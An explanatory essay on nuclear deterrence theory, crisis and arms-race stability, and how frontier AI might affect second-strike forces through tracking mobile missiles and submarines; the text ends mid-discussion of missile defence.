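# Why some weapons technologies produce stable deterrence and others do not, and where frontier AI falls

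## What stable deterrence is, and the technologies compared

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the potential attacker that it would not be worthwhile. The idea is older than nuclear weapons, but most of the theory dates from the late 1950s and 1960s, when American strategists asked how the United States and the Soviet Union could both hold nuclear arsenals without using them on each other. Neither country did, and nuclear-armed states have mostly refrained from attacking one another since. Analysts are much less confident that biological weapons, cyber operations or technologies that are still only predicted would produce the same restraint. The question now comes up for advanced AI too, partly because leading figures in the field often compare AI to nuclear weapons, as *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) observes.

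Deterrence by punishment discourages an attack by threatening to harm the attacker in return, while deterrence by denial does so by making the attack unlikely to succeed. Sea Power Centre's *Deterrence by Denial* (2025) dates the first definition of the pair to 1960. A submarine loaded with nuclear missiles deters by punishment because it can retaliate against a state that fires warheads, though it cannot stop them. An interceptor that shoots warheads down deters by denial.

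Deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment can interfere with each other. Christopher Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, gives the example of American missile defence. North Korea has few long-range missiles, so even a modest shield might persuade it that an attack would fail. But China could see the same shield as a way to intercept the few missiles it had left after an American first strike (an attack meant to destroy the other side's ability to hit back), which would weaken China's threat of retaliation.

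### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Deterrence that works in ordinary times may still fail in a crisis. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first, even when war looks likely. The economist Thomas Schelling described how it breaks down in a 1958 paper on surprise attack, using the example of a homeowner and a burglar who meet with guns drawn. Joshua Pollack, a nonproliferation researcher, revisited the paper in a 2017 talk to physicists. Suppose a surprise attack brings some advantage, but too little to make either side want war. State A still fears that State B may strike, which gives A a reason to strike first. B knows this, so it also has a reason to strike first, and A can work that out too. Each round of this reasoning adds a little to the motive to strike, and two states that would both have preferred peace may end up rushing to attack.

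Arms-race stability exists when building more weapons, or building them faster, brings too little advantage to be worth it. Officials use "strategic stability" to mean many things, including general international harmony, but these two conditions are usually at its core. PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) still uses them as the baseline definition.

James Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, argues that crisis instability and arms race instability are the same problem on different timescales. A state afraid of losing its nuclear forces to a first strike can fire them within minutes, put them on alert within hours or days, move existing missiles within months, or build new ones over years. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that Washington had examined a first-strike plan during the previous summer's Berlin crisis. According to Acton, this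 seems to have been part of why Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba.

A measure that improves crisis stability can weaken arms-race stability. For example, a nuclear missile carried by truck might travel with a fleet of dummy trucks. Chyba points out that the decoys make a first strike harder because the attacker no longer knows which trucks to hit, which improves crisis stability. But they also make the missiles harder to count, and treaty limits depend on counting. A rival that can't tell forty missiles from two hundred has good reason to assume two hundred and build more of its own, which weakens arms-race stability.

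Some critics think this vocabulary overstates the importance of hardware. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's legacy, finds little evidence that accidents, surprise attacks or runaway military escalation have been the main causes of modern wars. It also notes that deploying the Soviet SS-20 and American Pershing II missiles in Europe brought on the last great superpower crisis of the Cold War, even though the missiles had qualities, including mobility, that arms controllers had recommended as stabilising.

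Acton had already answered the general charge. He writes that advocates of stability never claimed that weapons start quarrels, only that once a quarrel has turned dangerous, for whatever reason, it is much better if nobody feels pressed to shoot first. That seems right, and it means that comparing technologies can show which of them would make a dangerous quarrel worse, but not which states will end up in one.

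### The weapons

Nuclear weapons release energy by splitting or fusing atomic nuclei, and one can destroy a city. Nine states have them: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not officially confirm having them. Most deterrence theory developed around one pair of these states. By 2017, Pollack counted at least five mistrustful pairs. The United States was in three of them and India in two, so a step either country takes with one rival in mind may alarm another.

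Biological weapons are bacteria, viruses or toxins deliberately prepared to cause disease or death. Several states built stocks of them in the twentieth century. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans them, and no government admits to having any. But the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after joining the treaty, and the US government has accused Russia and North Korea of keeping programmes today, so any list of holders is partly guesswork. The possible damage is great enough to affect nuclear policy. Chyba notes that the Obama administration cited advanced bioweapons as one reason for not declaring that American nuclear weapons served solely to deter nuclear attack.

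Cyber weapons are software and techniques for breaking into computer systems to disrupt or corrupt them, or to damage the machinery they run. Many states and criminal groups have them. They have been used often, for example to sabotage uranium centrifuges and to interfere in elections, though Chyba judged in 2020 that their greatest potential effect in a war had not yet been demonstrated.

Molecular manufacturing is a predicted form of nanotechnology in which machines would build products, including copies of themselves, molecule by molecule. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in the 1980s, but nobody has built such a machine. This report includes it because people who took the prediction seriously tried to think through what an arms race in it would look like, well before frontier AI raised similar questions.

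### Frontier AI in three roles

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including unreleased ones. Private companies, mainly American and Chinese, build most of them.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and reports a common objection to the comparison: nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the entire economy. Hatz thinks the comparison is still worth making because the language of deterrence helps people state precisely where the two cases differ. That language does help, provided people specify which AI they are comparing with nuclear weapons.

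A state may hold frontier AI as a capability, such as a model that can find and exploit flaws in a rival's networks, and the question is then what stops the state from using it against the rival. Frontier AI may also be an unfinished project that a rival would like to stop before it is complete. Or it may be a tool that changes other weapons, as when software searches satellite images for the truck-borne missiles that another country's nuclear deterrent depends on.

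Some proposals for AI deterrence concern states that already have the capability, while others aim to stop states from acquiring it. Among the works that Hatz covers, Baum and colleagues take the first approach, suggesting that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each credibly threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. Hendrycks and colleagues take the second, proposing Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence discourages a state from firing weapons it has already built, whereas MAIM would discourage it from finishing the project. A closer nuclear parallel is the threat of a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

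A comparison that doesn't separate AI's roles gives muddled answers even to simple questions, such as whether a rival can check what a state is doing with AI. A project in progress needs very large numbers of chips, which are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. According to several sources in Hatz's review, this may give inspectors a way to monitor it. A finished model is harder to check because it is a file that its owner can easily copy and store. If the worry is AI that hunts for missiles, the satellites feeding it data are easy to count whatever the software is like, and Chyba rates limits on their numbers and orbits as strongly verifiable. Two people who disagree about whether states could verify limits on AI may therefore both be right, if they have different roles in mind.

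A more serious mistake is to infer from AI's danger to nuclear stability that a threat of sabotage can hold back an AI project as reliably as a threat of retaliation holds back a nuclear attack. If AI could locate hidden missiles, that would be a good reason to worry about nuclear stability. But the reliability of a sabotage threat depends instead on what spies can find out and how much lasting damage saboteurs can do.

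### Where the list of properties comes from

In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) asked when a state can make itself safer without making its neighbours less safe. The security dilemma is the usual case, in which it cannot. He found that the answer depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell the two apart.

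Having the advantage covers two things, which correspond to the two kinds of stability. The first is cost. If a state can offset each dollar of its rival's attacking forces with less than a dollar of defence, each response in an arms race is smaller than the move that provoked it, and the race dies down. The second is timing, meaning whether a state with its existing forces does better to strike first or wait to be attacked. Where striking first is better, tension itself raises the chance of war.

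When weapons for attack can be told apart from weapons for defence, a peaceful state can prove that it is peaceful by what it builds. A country that builds little besides fortresses, for example, poses little threat because fortresses cannot be used to invade. Delegates to the disarmament conferences between the world wars spent much time trying to classify weapons this way, and the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga objected that a weapon's classification depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Jervis conceded that many cases are undecidable but thought that enough are clear for the distinction to be useful. He combined the two variables into four possible worlds.

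| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Attack and defence look alike | Doubly dangerous; Europe before 1914 came close | A security dilemma, but a mild one; most of history |
| Attack and defence look different | Aggression is possible, but gives warning | Doubly stable |

Nuclear weapons fit this scheme oddly. Nobody can shield a city from a large nuclear attack, but Jervis reasoned that if the victim can still hit back, attacking makes no sense, and the result is the same as if defence had the advantage. This reverses the usual labels. A submarine's missiles count as defensive because they can devastate cities but are little use for hunting the enemy's submarines. A shield over one's own population counts as offensive, because a state that need not fear retaliation is free to strike. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, had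 already noted the uncomfortable implication that "inhumane" weapons, which can hurt people but cannot reach the other side's strategic forces, have a certain virtue because they give neither side a reason to strike first. He likened the standoff to an exchange of hostages.

Jervis's examples were forts, tanks, ships and missiles, which a rival can usually see and count. Chyba, an astrophysicist and former US National Security Council staff member, wanted a way to assess technologies that a rival may not be able to see or count. In 2020 he sorted his questions into three groups.

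On pace and diffusion, Chyba first asks whether the technology is a weapon or an enabling technology, which has broad military uses but is not itself a weapon. AI is his standard example of an enabling technology. He then asks how quickly the technology will spread, whether it is developing too fast for negotiators to keep up, and whether a state can make important advances that its rivals never see. A missile shield needs tests that others can watch, but cyber weapons and a government's advances in AI may stay unknown until someone uses them, or even longer. Chyba expects a state that can't see its rivals' progress to assume the worst.

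Under deterrence and defence, he asks whether an attack could do enough damage to provoke a nuclear response, whether the victim could tell who did it, and whether any available defence would reassure or frighten a rival. He also asks whether an innocent or limited use could be mistaken for the start of a first strike. Someone who breaks into a military command network may only want to read what is there, but the owner cannot easily distinguish that from preparations to shut the network down. Madariaga's objection applies here too, and is harder to answer because there is no physical weapon to look at.

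The last group concerns decisions in a crisis: whether the technology makes a first strike so much more effective that the other side would launch early, whether it leaves leaders less time to think, and whether the systems involved are so complex and fast that serious accidents become likely.

Chyba considered only the major nuclear powers and the risk that they would use nuclear weapons, so in his scheme a cyber attack matters mainly as a path to nuclear war. His list needs some adapting to assess whether a technology could support stable deterrence of its own. His point about secrecy, for instance, needs the addition that a threat can't deter anyone who doesn't know about it. He also notes that rapid diffusion may shrink the reward for being first, but it increases the number of parties to deter as well.

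Nor does the technology alone settle the answers. Britain launched the first aircraft carrier in 1917 and for years regarded carriers as scouts for its battleships; it was the American and Japanese navies that saw what they could do. With that caution, the properties drawn from Jervis and Chyba come down to these questions, to put to each technology and, for AI, to each of its roles:

- After the worst first strike that a rival could manage, can the victim still retaliate with unacceptable damage?
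- Is a lead of a few months or years worth racing for, or worth attacking a rival to prevent?
- Can a state check, by spying or by agreed access, whether its rival is keeping to a limit?
- Can a state show what it is able to do without losing the ability by showing it?
- Can the victim of an attack establish who carried it out, with enough confidence to respond?
- How cheaply can others copy the technology, and if a great many can, is defence good enough to do the work that threats of punishment no longer do?

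## How survivable retaliation made nuclear deterrence stable

A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. The United States and the Soviet Union both eventually had one, and this is the usual explanation of why neither attacked the other. If the victim can always hit back hard, striking first gains very little, so each side has much less reason to attack out of fear that the other is about to.

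### How much fear it takes to start a war

Consider a state in a crisis that can either strike now or wait. Let P be the value it places on peace, F the value of a war in which it strikes first, and S the value of a war in which its rival does. If q is the chance that the rival will attack, waiting brings peace with probability 1 − q and the rival's first blow with probability q, so on average it is worth (1 − q)P + qS. Striking is worth F. The state does better to strike when

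q > (P − F) / (P − S)

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this threshold the "critical risk". He was then an economist at RAND, the research institute where much of American nuclear strategy took shape. The table below illustrates the formula with invented values. Being struck first is worth −100 throughout.

| Value of striking first | Threshold when peace is worth 0 | Threshold when peace is worth −50 |
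|---|---|---|
| −95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| −60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| −10 | 0.10 | None: striking is better than peace |

In the top row, enough of the rival's weapons survive a first strike to do almost as much damage as if the rival had gone first. If peace is valued at 0, a state in that position should wait unless it is more than 95 per cent sure that an attack is coming. In the bottom row, a first strike destroys nearly everything the rival could retaliate with, and striking first becomes the better choice once the state thinks the chance of an attack is just over one in ten. War is equally bad for a state that is struck first in every row, but how much of the damage it could escape by going first varies, so two pairs of rivals with equally destructive weapons can be in very different danger.

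The last column shows the effect of a fall in the value of peace, which Ellsberg says could come from losses in a limited war or uprisings at home. This fall cuts the threshold from 0.60 to 0.20 when a first strike is worth −60, but barely changes it when a first strike is worth −95. Survivable retaliation therefore matters most in a bad crisis, when the other reasons for restraint have weakened.

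Ellsberg applied this reasoning to placing American intermediate-range missiles on fixed, unprotected sites in Europe, which was meant to strengthen deterrence but would have weakened it. The Soviet Union could destroy the missiles in a surprise attack, so they would hardly worsen its prospects if it struck first, but they would make an American first strike much worse for it. Suppose peace is worth 0 to Moscow and striking first is worth −60, and the missiles lower the value of being struck from −100 to −150. Moscow would then do better to strike first if it thought the probability of an American attack was above 0.4, instead of 0.6. It would also have more reason to expect an attack, because the missiles would be useful mainly in an American first strike.

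### Whether fear feeds on itself

The formula takes the chance of attack as given. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) asked whether two rational opponents could raise that chance just by worrying about each other's worries. His mathematics led to a more complicated answer than the burglar story, which suggests that they could.

He built a simple game in which each player gets 1 if neither attacks, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one, and 0 if both attack at once. He then gave each player some probability of attacking even when it should not, through irrationality or by mistake, and assumed that both players know these probabilities. If the probability is 0.2 for both, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.4, so both choose to hold back. If one player's probability rises above 0.5, the other is better off attacking. The first player can anticipate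 this, so it attacks too.

Fear in this game is all or nothing, and a small fear does not grow into a larger one. If the homeowner and the burglar each know that the other is unlikely enough to shoot that shooting first isn't worthwhile, neither has further reason to worry.

Schelling found that fear compounds when people shoot from nervousness, and also when calm governments rely on warning systems that make mistakes. Such a system can mistake a seagull for a bomber or a bomber for a seagull, and on a fixed budget, reducing one error makes the other more likely. A government that becomes more afraid of attack will sensibly accept more false alarms. That makes it more likely to launch by mistake, which gives its rival more to fear, and the rival adjusts its own system in the same way.

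Both governments would be safer if they agreed to make their systems less sensitive. But sensitivity depends largely on how long leaders are prepared to wait for certainty, which a rival can't see. Schelling therefore looked for visible measures, such as giving up forces suited to surprise attack. He even suggested that the richer side might pay to improve the other's warning system, since the improvement would make both sides safer.

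Survivable weapons also reduce the danger from false alarms. A government that knows it can retaliate after an attack has less need to react to the first sign of one, so it can use a warning system that requires stronger evidence before raising an alarm.

### Why numbers and basing matter

The advantage of striking first depends on what survives the strike. Suppose two states each have 1,000 missiles in silos, each missile carries one warhead, and each warhead has a 0.6 chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. An attacker that fires all its missiles destroys about 600 of the victim's, leaving the victim with about 400 and itself with none.

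If every missile instead carries ten warheads, the attacker can aim two at each silo using only 200 missiles. Assuming misses are independent, each silo has a 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 chance of surviving, so the victim keeps about 160 missiles and the attacker keeps 800. Even this attack would be reckless, because the victim's 160 missiles carry 1,600 warheads, more than enough to devastate a country. But on the same assumption, aiming four warheads at each silo would leave the victim about 26 missiles and the attacker 600. The silos are more vulnerable only because the attacker has enough warheads to hit each one several times.

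Schelling used similar arithmetic to argue that large equal forces can be safer than small ones. He supposed that to deter an attack, a state needs 100 missiles that would survive it, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. The attacker either fires all its missiles at once or fires in waves without seeing which targets it has already destroyed. The table gives his figures, and the last column shows them recalculated for missiles that carry ten warheads each.

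| Missiles on the defending side | Attacking missiles needed, one warhead each | Attacking missiles needed, ten warheads each |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Just over 200 | Just over 20 |
| 400 | More than 800 | More than 80 |
| 800 | More than 2,400 | More than 240 |

With one warhead per missile, an attacker needs only slightly more missiles than a defender with 200, but three times as many as a defender with 800. Secretly building a few dozen extra missiles could therefore upset the balance when forces are small but not when they are large, so larger forces also make cheating on a treaty less tempting. Schelling warned that this was too simple to be a strong argument for arms races. He wanted only to show that disarmament does not automatically bring stability.

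The last column shows how much his argument depended on the missiles of his day. When each missile carries ten warheads, larger forces are still harder to destroy, but the attacker never needs as many missiles as the defender. Two equal forces in silos could then each attack the other successfully.

Chyba uses multiple warheads as his example of a technology whose effect on stability depends on how states deploy it. A multiple-warhead missile in a silo invites attack, because an enemy can hope to destroy all its warheads with one or two of its own. The same kind of missile on a submarine does not, as long as the enemy can't find the submarine. Chyba adds that multiple warheads at sea may still do some harm to stability, since they increase a rival's fear of an overwhelming first strike.

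To show why basing matters, Schelling argued that 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 per cent chance of surviving. The number of weapons on each side is therefore a poor guide to who is deterred.

### From vulnerable bombers to submarines

In the 1950s, most writers on nuclear strategy believed that nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate by themselves. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer had compared the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only by risking its own life. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the RAND strategist Wohlstetter (1958) replied that deterrence "is not automatic". A state had to be able to retaliate after an enemy's first strike, and Wohlstetter thought the United States might lack that ability at critical points in the 1960s.

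Wohlstetter examined a claim by the journalist Richard Rovere that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Rovere was assuming that the ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter calculated that even if the bombers were kept at ten separate sites in extremely strong shelters, the chance of one surviving an attack by that many missiles would be about one in a million.

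The United States could not buy safety by adding bombers either. A squadron and its supporting aircraft might cost half a billion dollars over five years, while a Soviet missile that could destroy it cost perhaps 16 million. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter estimated that the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one. He also pointed out that Soviet leaders might not expect war to destroy their country. The Soviet Union had recovered after losing more than 20 million people in the Second World War, and he thought that in some circumstances its leaders might expect to lose considerably fewer in a nuclear war they started.

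Surviving an attack was only one of six things he said a retaliatory force had to do. It also had to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, receive the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences there, and destroy its targets. No weapon then in prospect was best at all six. Submarines carrying the new Polaris missile would be hard to destroy, but an enemy might jam their communications or wipe out the headquarters that gave them orders. Polaris and Minuteman, a missile that could be sheltered underground, were both small, so they could carry few decoys to confuse defences and might do little damage to a population in good shelters.

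The Soviet missile force of the early 1960s was far smaller than many Americans had feared, so the immediate danger was less than Wohlstetter thought. His distinction between being able to strike first and being able to strike second held up better. Polaris submarines began their patrols in 1960, and the first Minuteman missiles entered silos in 1962. The Soviet Union also built hardened silos and missile submarines during the decade.

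Silos helped missiles survive an attack because the attacker had to hit them accurately. Schelling observed that a missile landing two or three miles off target will still destroy a large city, but a weapon buried under reinforced concrete can survive such a miss. This protection weakened as missiles became more accurate, which is why the combination of accuracy and multiple warheads worried strategists so much.

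Submarines were a more lasting answer. Schelling argued that the US Navy had to look for ways to detect submarines, if only to learn how to hide its own, but that Americans should hope it found none. He thought it would even help if the Soviet Union had invulnerable submarines too, since a Soviet government that did not fear for its missiles would have less reason to fire them early. The same reasoning explains the current concern that new sensors and AI could track submarines and mobile missiles. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) say in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that such tracking could weaken deterrence and set off an arms race.

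### Leaving cities undefended

The remaining step was to limit defences against missiles. The case for doing so depends on what the defences protect. Schelling compared defending Chicago with defending the bombers and missiles that would retaliate for its destruction. An even chance of saving Chicago from one large bomb is little comfort to its residents, but saving a good share of the retaliatory force may be enough for deterrence, because the attacker then knows that heavy retaliation will follow.

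Cost was another reason to rely on retaliation. In the 1960s the Air Force general Glenn Kent spent most of a year studying every available means of limiting the damage from a Soviet attack, from interceptors to fallout shelters. According to his memoir *Thinking About America's Defense*, the study concluded that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such investment with a larger attack for less money. This helped shift American policy from limiting damage to ensuring a second strike.

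The United States and the Soviet Union wrote that conclusion into law in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited each country to two small defended areas, later reduced to one. The treaty relied on each side's ability to check what the other was building. The United States left it in 2002.

Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, found that a nationwide missile shield on either side would generally make a first strike more tempting. A low enough level of defence might stop an accidental launch or a small third country's missiles without threatening the other superpower's ability to retaliate, but the first phase of the shield that the United States was then planning seemed to exceed that level.

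### Attempts to measure the result

By the late 1980s, RAND analysts were trying to measure how stable deterrence was. They used the term "first-strike stability", which means much the same as crisis stability. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) made the same comparison as Ellsberg, between how bad it would be to strike first and how bad it would be to wait and risk an attack, for various possible American and Soviet forces.

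They found no undue instability in the forces that existed at the time. They also found that cutting the number of weapons would do little good by itself and might do harm, because the kinds of weapons and how they were based mattered more. Schelling's table suggests one reason. If two states each cut their silo missiles from 800 to 200, the number of warheads needed for a successful attack falls from 2,400 to about 200.

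Davis, a colleague at RAND, doubted that such calculations captured how a war would begin. In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (1989), Davis wrote short stories that led plausibly to a nuclear first strike, then compared them with what psychologists know about bad decisions. In most of the stories, leaders acted from desperation or fatalism and calculated little. They came to believe that total war was inevitable and imminent, or that the enemy was almost certain to strike first.

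This is a serious problem for the formula, because a leader who is certain of being attacked puts the probability of attack at 1, above any lower threshold. Even in the safest row of the first table, where retaliation is nearly as bad as being struck first, such a leader would do slightly better to strike. Survivable forces make it much harder to justify attacking on a suspicion, but they offer less protection against a leader who is certain an attack is coming.

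Davis therefore gave as much attention to doctrine as to hardware. Plans for quick retaliation against the enemy's leaders, command posts and missiles encourage officers to think about striking first, when those targets are easier to hit. He thought leaders needed constant reminding that even a first strike would not save their countries.

### The near misses

The most famous near miss took place on the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships were dropping depth charges to make it surface. Documents and testimony published by the National Security Archive (2012), a research group in Washington, describe extreme heat and failing equipment on the Soviet submarines near Cuba. History News Network's *Newly Translated Documents Give Fuller Picture of Nuclear Danger* reports that the commander, blinded and disoriented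 by the American tactics, panicked and came close to firing. In Nautilus's account, two of the three senior officers thought they were under full-scale attack and wanted to launch, but the third, Vasily Arkhipov, refused.

It is hard to know how close they came, because the story depends on a few men's memories. According to the National Security Archive, Arkhipov was the only remaining eyewitness to the events on the conning tower when he described the incident at a conference in 1997.

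The incident does not fit the theory well. Nobody on B-59 was calculating whether a first strike would disarm the United States. The crew were out of contact with Moscow and did not know whether a war had begun, an extreme case of Wohlstetter's communications hurdle. Hiding a submarine protects its weapons but can also leave its officers to decide alone whether to use them. The incident is also an imperfect test of mutual second-strike capability, because the Soviet long-range force in 1962 was still small and vulnerable.

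By 1983 both sides had large forces that could survive an attack, but a serious false alarm still happened. On 26 September a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then several more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false and told his superiors it was a malfunction. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. His reasoning relied on the Soviet force being so large that only an enormous attack would have been worth making, but the outcome also depended on which officer was on duty.

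These cases have persuaded some scholars that luck deserves much of the credit for the long nuclear peace. Dean Acheson, a former US secretary of state who advised President Kennedy during the Cuban crisis, attributed its outcome to "plain dumb luck". Kalanyos, in *What Luck Has to Do With It*, uses the false alarm and Able Archer, a NATO exercise held that November, to argue that luck was an essential part of preventing nuclear war. Pelopidas (2020), in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, criticizes scholars for failing to account for the role of luck, which political and military leaders have long admitted.

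The long absence of nuclear war does not refute them. If the risk had been 1 per cent a year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war would still be about 46 per cent. The record is therefore compatible with an unacceptably high risk.

Luck and survivable forces can both help explain why the near misses did not lead to nuclear war. A secure force cannot prevent a false alarm, but it makes doubting one much less dangerous, so a cautious officer is more likely to prevail. If either government had believed in 1983 that it would lose its whole arsenal within half an hour unless it fired, far more would have depended on Petrov. The near misses are good evidence that second-strike capability was insufficient, but they give little reason to think it had no effect.

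### Kroenig's objection

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?* (2021) that the focus on forces and first strikes is misplaced, because states use new weapons to pursue aims they already have. In his view, the United States and its allies want to preserve the existing international order, so better weapons in their hands will mostly reinforce peace. He says Russia and China want to revise that order, and better weapons may tempt them to seize territory from a neighbour. He cites a dataset in which Moscow initiated 13 of the 17 Cold War crises between the Soviet Union and its nuclear-armed opponents.

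He makes two further criticisms of the theory. First, he argues that "use it or lose it", the idea that a state will fire vulnerable weapons before it loses them, is a false dilemma. A state in a crisis has many options, and starting a nuclear war is the riskiest. Second, the theory associates peace with an even balance of power, whereas research on the causes of war finds that even balances are more dangerous. Evenly matched rivals can disagree about who would win, which makes it harder for them to settle. Clear nuclear superiority might therefore be more stable than parity.

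The first criticism applies to the slogan more than to the formula, in which Ellsberg let "wait" stand for the best alternative to striking, such as sending submarines to sea or opening talks. If such options are good, the threshold is high and Kroenig is right that nobody will fire. The danger arises when vulnerable forces make every alternative look bad.

The second criticism does not count against the theory, because Schelling said explicitly that deterrence did not depend on equality between the two sides. It depended on neither side being able to destroy the other's ability to strike back, and a small force at sea can meet that condition against a much larger one. The theory is therefore consistent with one side having nuclear superiority, as long as that superiority does not threaten the other's ability to retaliate.

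Kroenig's argument is stronger on politics. The formula includes a value for peace and an estimate of the rival's intentions, and neither comes from engineering. A government that is content with its borders will value peace more than one that is not. But he finds it extremely difficult to imagine Washington using a new military advantage to attack Russia or China, and his argument holds only if Moscow and Beijing find it equally difficult. Khrushchev did not find such an attack hard to imagine in 1962, after learning that Washington had examined a first-strike plan. If Russia and China doubt American restraint, they will fear an American ability to destroy their missiles whatever Washington intends.

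The war that worries Kroenig most would begin with a rapid seizure of territory, unlike the wars that Schelling and Ellsberg analysed. A new weapon might let Russia overrun a neighbour, or China take Taiwan, before the United States could respond. The United States would then have to choose between abandoning a partner and fighting a nuclear-armed state, and a conventional war could escalate from there. This could happen even if the weapon threatened no missile submarines, because secure retaliation removes the reward for a nuclear first strike but not for seizing territory quickly and daring the other side to respond.

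## Whether AI can put nuclear retaliation at risk

A state would have little reason to fear nuclear retaliation if it could destroy all of an enemy's weapons, shoot down any that were launched, or cut them off from the people who give the order to fire. Since the 1960s no state has been able to do any of this reliably against a large arsenal. AI might help, because part of the difficulty is finding faint signals in more data than human analysts can read.

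Experts disagree about how much AI would threaten nuclear retaliation. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that the ability to retaliate will probably survive. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could make a disarming first strike feasible by the mid-2030s.

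### Finding mobile missiles

Russia and China keep some of their missiles on large trucks, which can hide in tunnels or under netting and then drive somewhere else. An attacker needs to know roughly where every truck will be when the attacking warheads land.

AI is well suited to finding missile launchers. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review, and Winter-Levy points out that China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives software plenty of pictures to learn from. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, expects phone data to help too. Bracken compares this to a car insurer's app that learns how a customer drives and can tell when a teenager is driving instead. A crew's habits could reveal a launcher in the same way.

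But warheads take time to arrive, and the truck keeps moving. If the truck travels at speed v and was last seen t hours before impact, it could be anywhere in a circle of radius vt. If each warhead disables launchers within a distance r, covering that circle takes roughly (vt/r)² warheads. The table uses an invented r of 3 kilometres and doesn't account for overlap between explosions or for trucks mostly keeping to roads.

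| Age of the sighting at impact | Warheads needed, truck at 40 km/h | Warheads needed, truck at 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 44 | 178 |
| 10 minutes | 5 | 20 |
| 3 minutes | 1 | 2 |

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, so even a perfect sighting of the target at launch is half an hour old when the missile arrives. Pimpale estimates that a submarine-launched missile on a flattened path could cover 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes. AI matters most if it can keep tracking the target and send updates to missiles in flight.

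The defender has cheap ways to respond. Doubling a truck's speed quadruples the number of warheads the attacker needs, and Winter-Levy stresses that this takes no advanced technology. Decoy trucks and netting over roads would also help. In a crisis the defender could attack the satellites, though that would be very provocative. MacDonald (2023) argues in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that other scholars vastly underestimate how hard tracking is because they implicitly assume that the trucks' owners will operate them badly.

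AI may put nuclear retaliation at risk in one important respect. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* observes that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime. A surprise attack would not need to track launchers that were still parked. Keeping more of them on the road would fix this, but it would also cause more wear and more accidents.

### Finding submarines

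Submarines are harder to find. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar and nearly all light. Low-frequency sound travels far, but it arrives distorted and mixed with the noise of shipping. Modern nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other.

AI could combine weak clues to a submarine's location, such as faint sounds, the disturbance its steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field, and the slight wake it leaves on the surface. Pimpale imagines a large constellation of radar satellites looking for wakes, along with satellites carrying lasers that could detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres. Underwater drones would then follow whatever the satellites found.

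Each part of this system has a weakness. Wakes are detectable only in certain conditions, and the lasers need clear weather. Today's drones have low endurance and can communicate covertly only over limited distances. A network covering the whole ocean would need sensors in waters that Russia and China patrol, where either country could sabotage them. The defender can jam sensors, or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Winter-Levy cites an analysis in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

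Physics doesn't guarantee the safety of missile submarines. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. But the United States never came close to being able to destroy all of the submarines at once, and a single one that it missed may carry as many as 200 warheads.

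### Intercepting what survives

Missile defence could make up for an incomplete first strike by stopping the surviving warheads. Pimpale puts the current American force at 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting. If misses are independent, firing four interceptors at each warhead gives a 96 per cent chance of stopping it. The 44 interceptors would then cover only 11 warheads, with about a 63 per cent chance of stopping all 11. The United States would need ten interceptors per warhead, or 2,000 in total, to have a better than 90 per cent chance of stopping all 200 warheads from one submarine, even if the submarine released no decoys.

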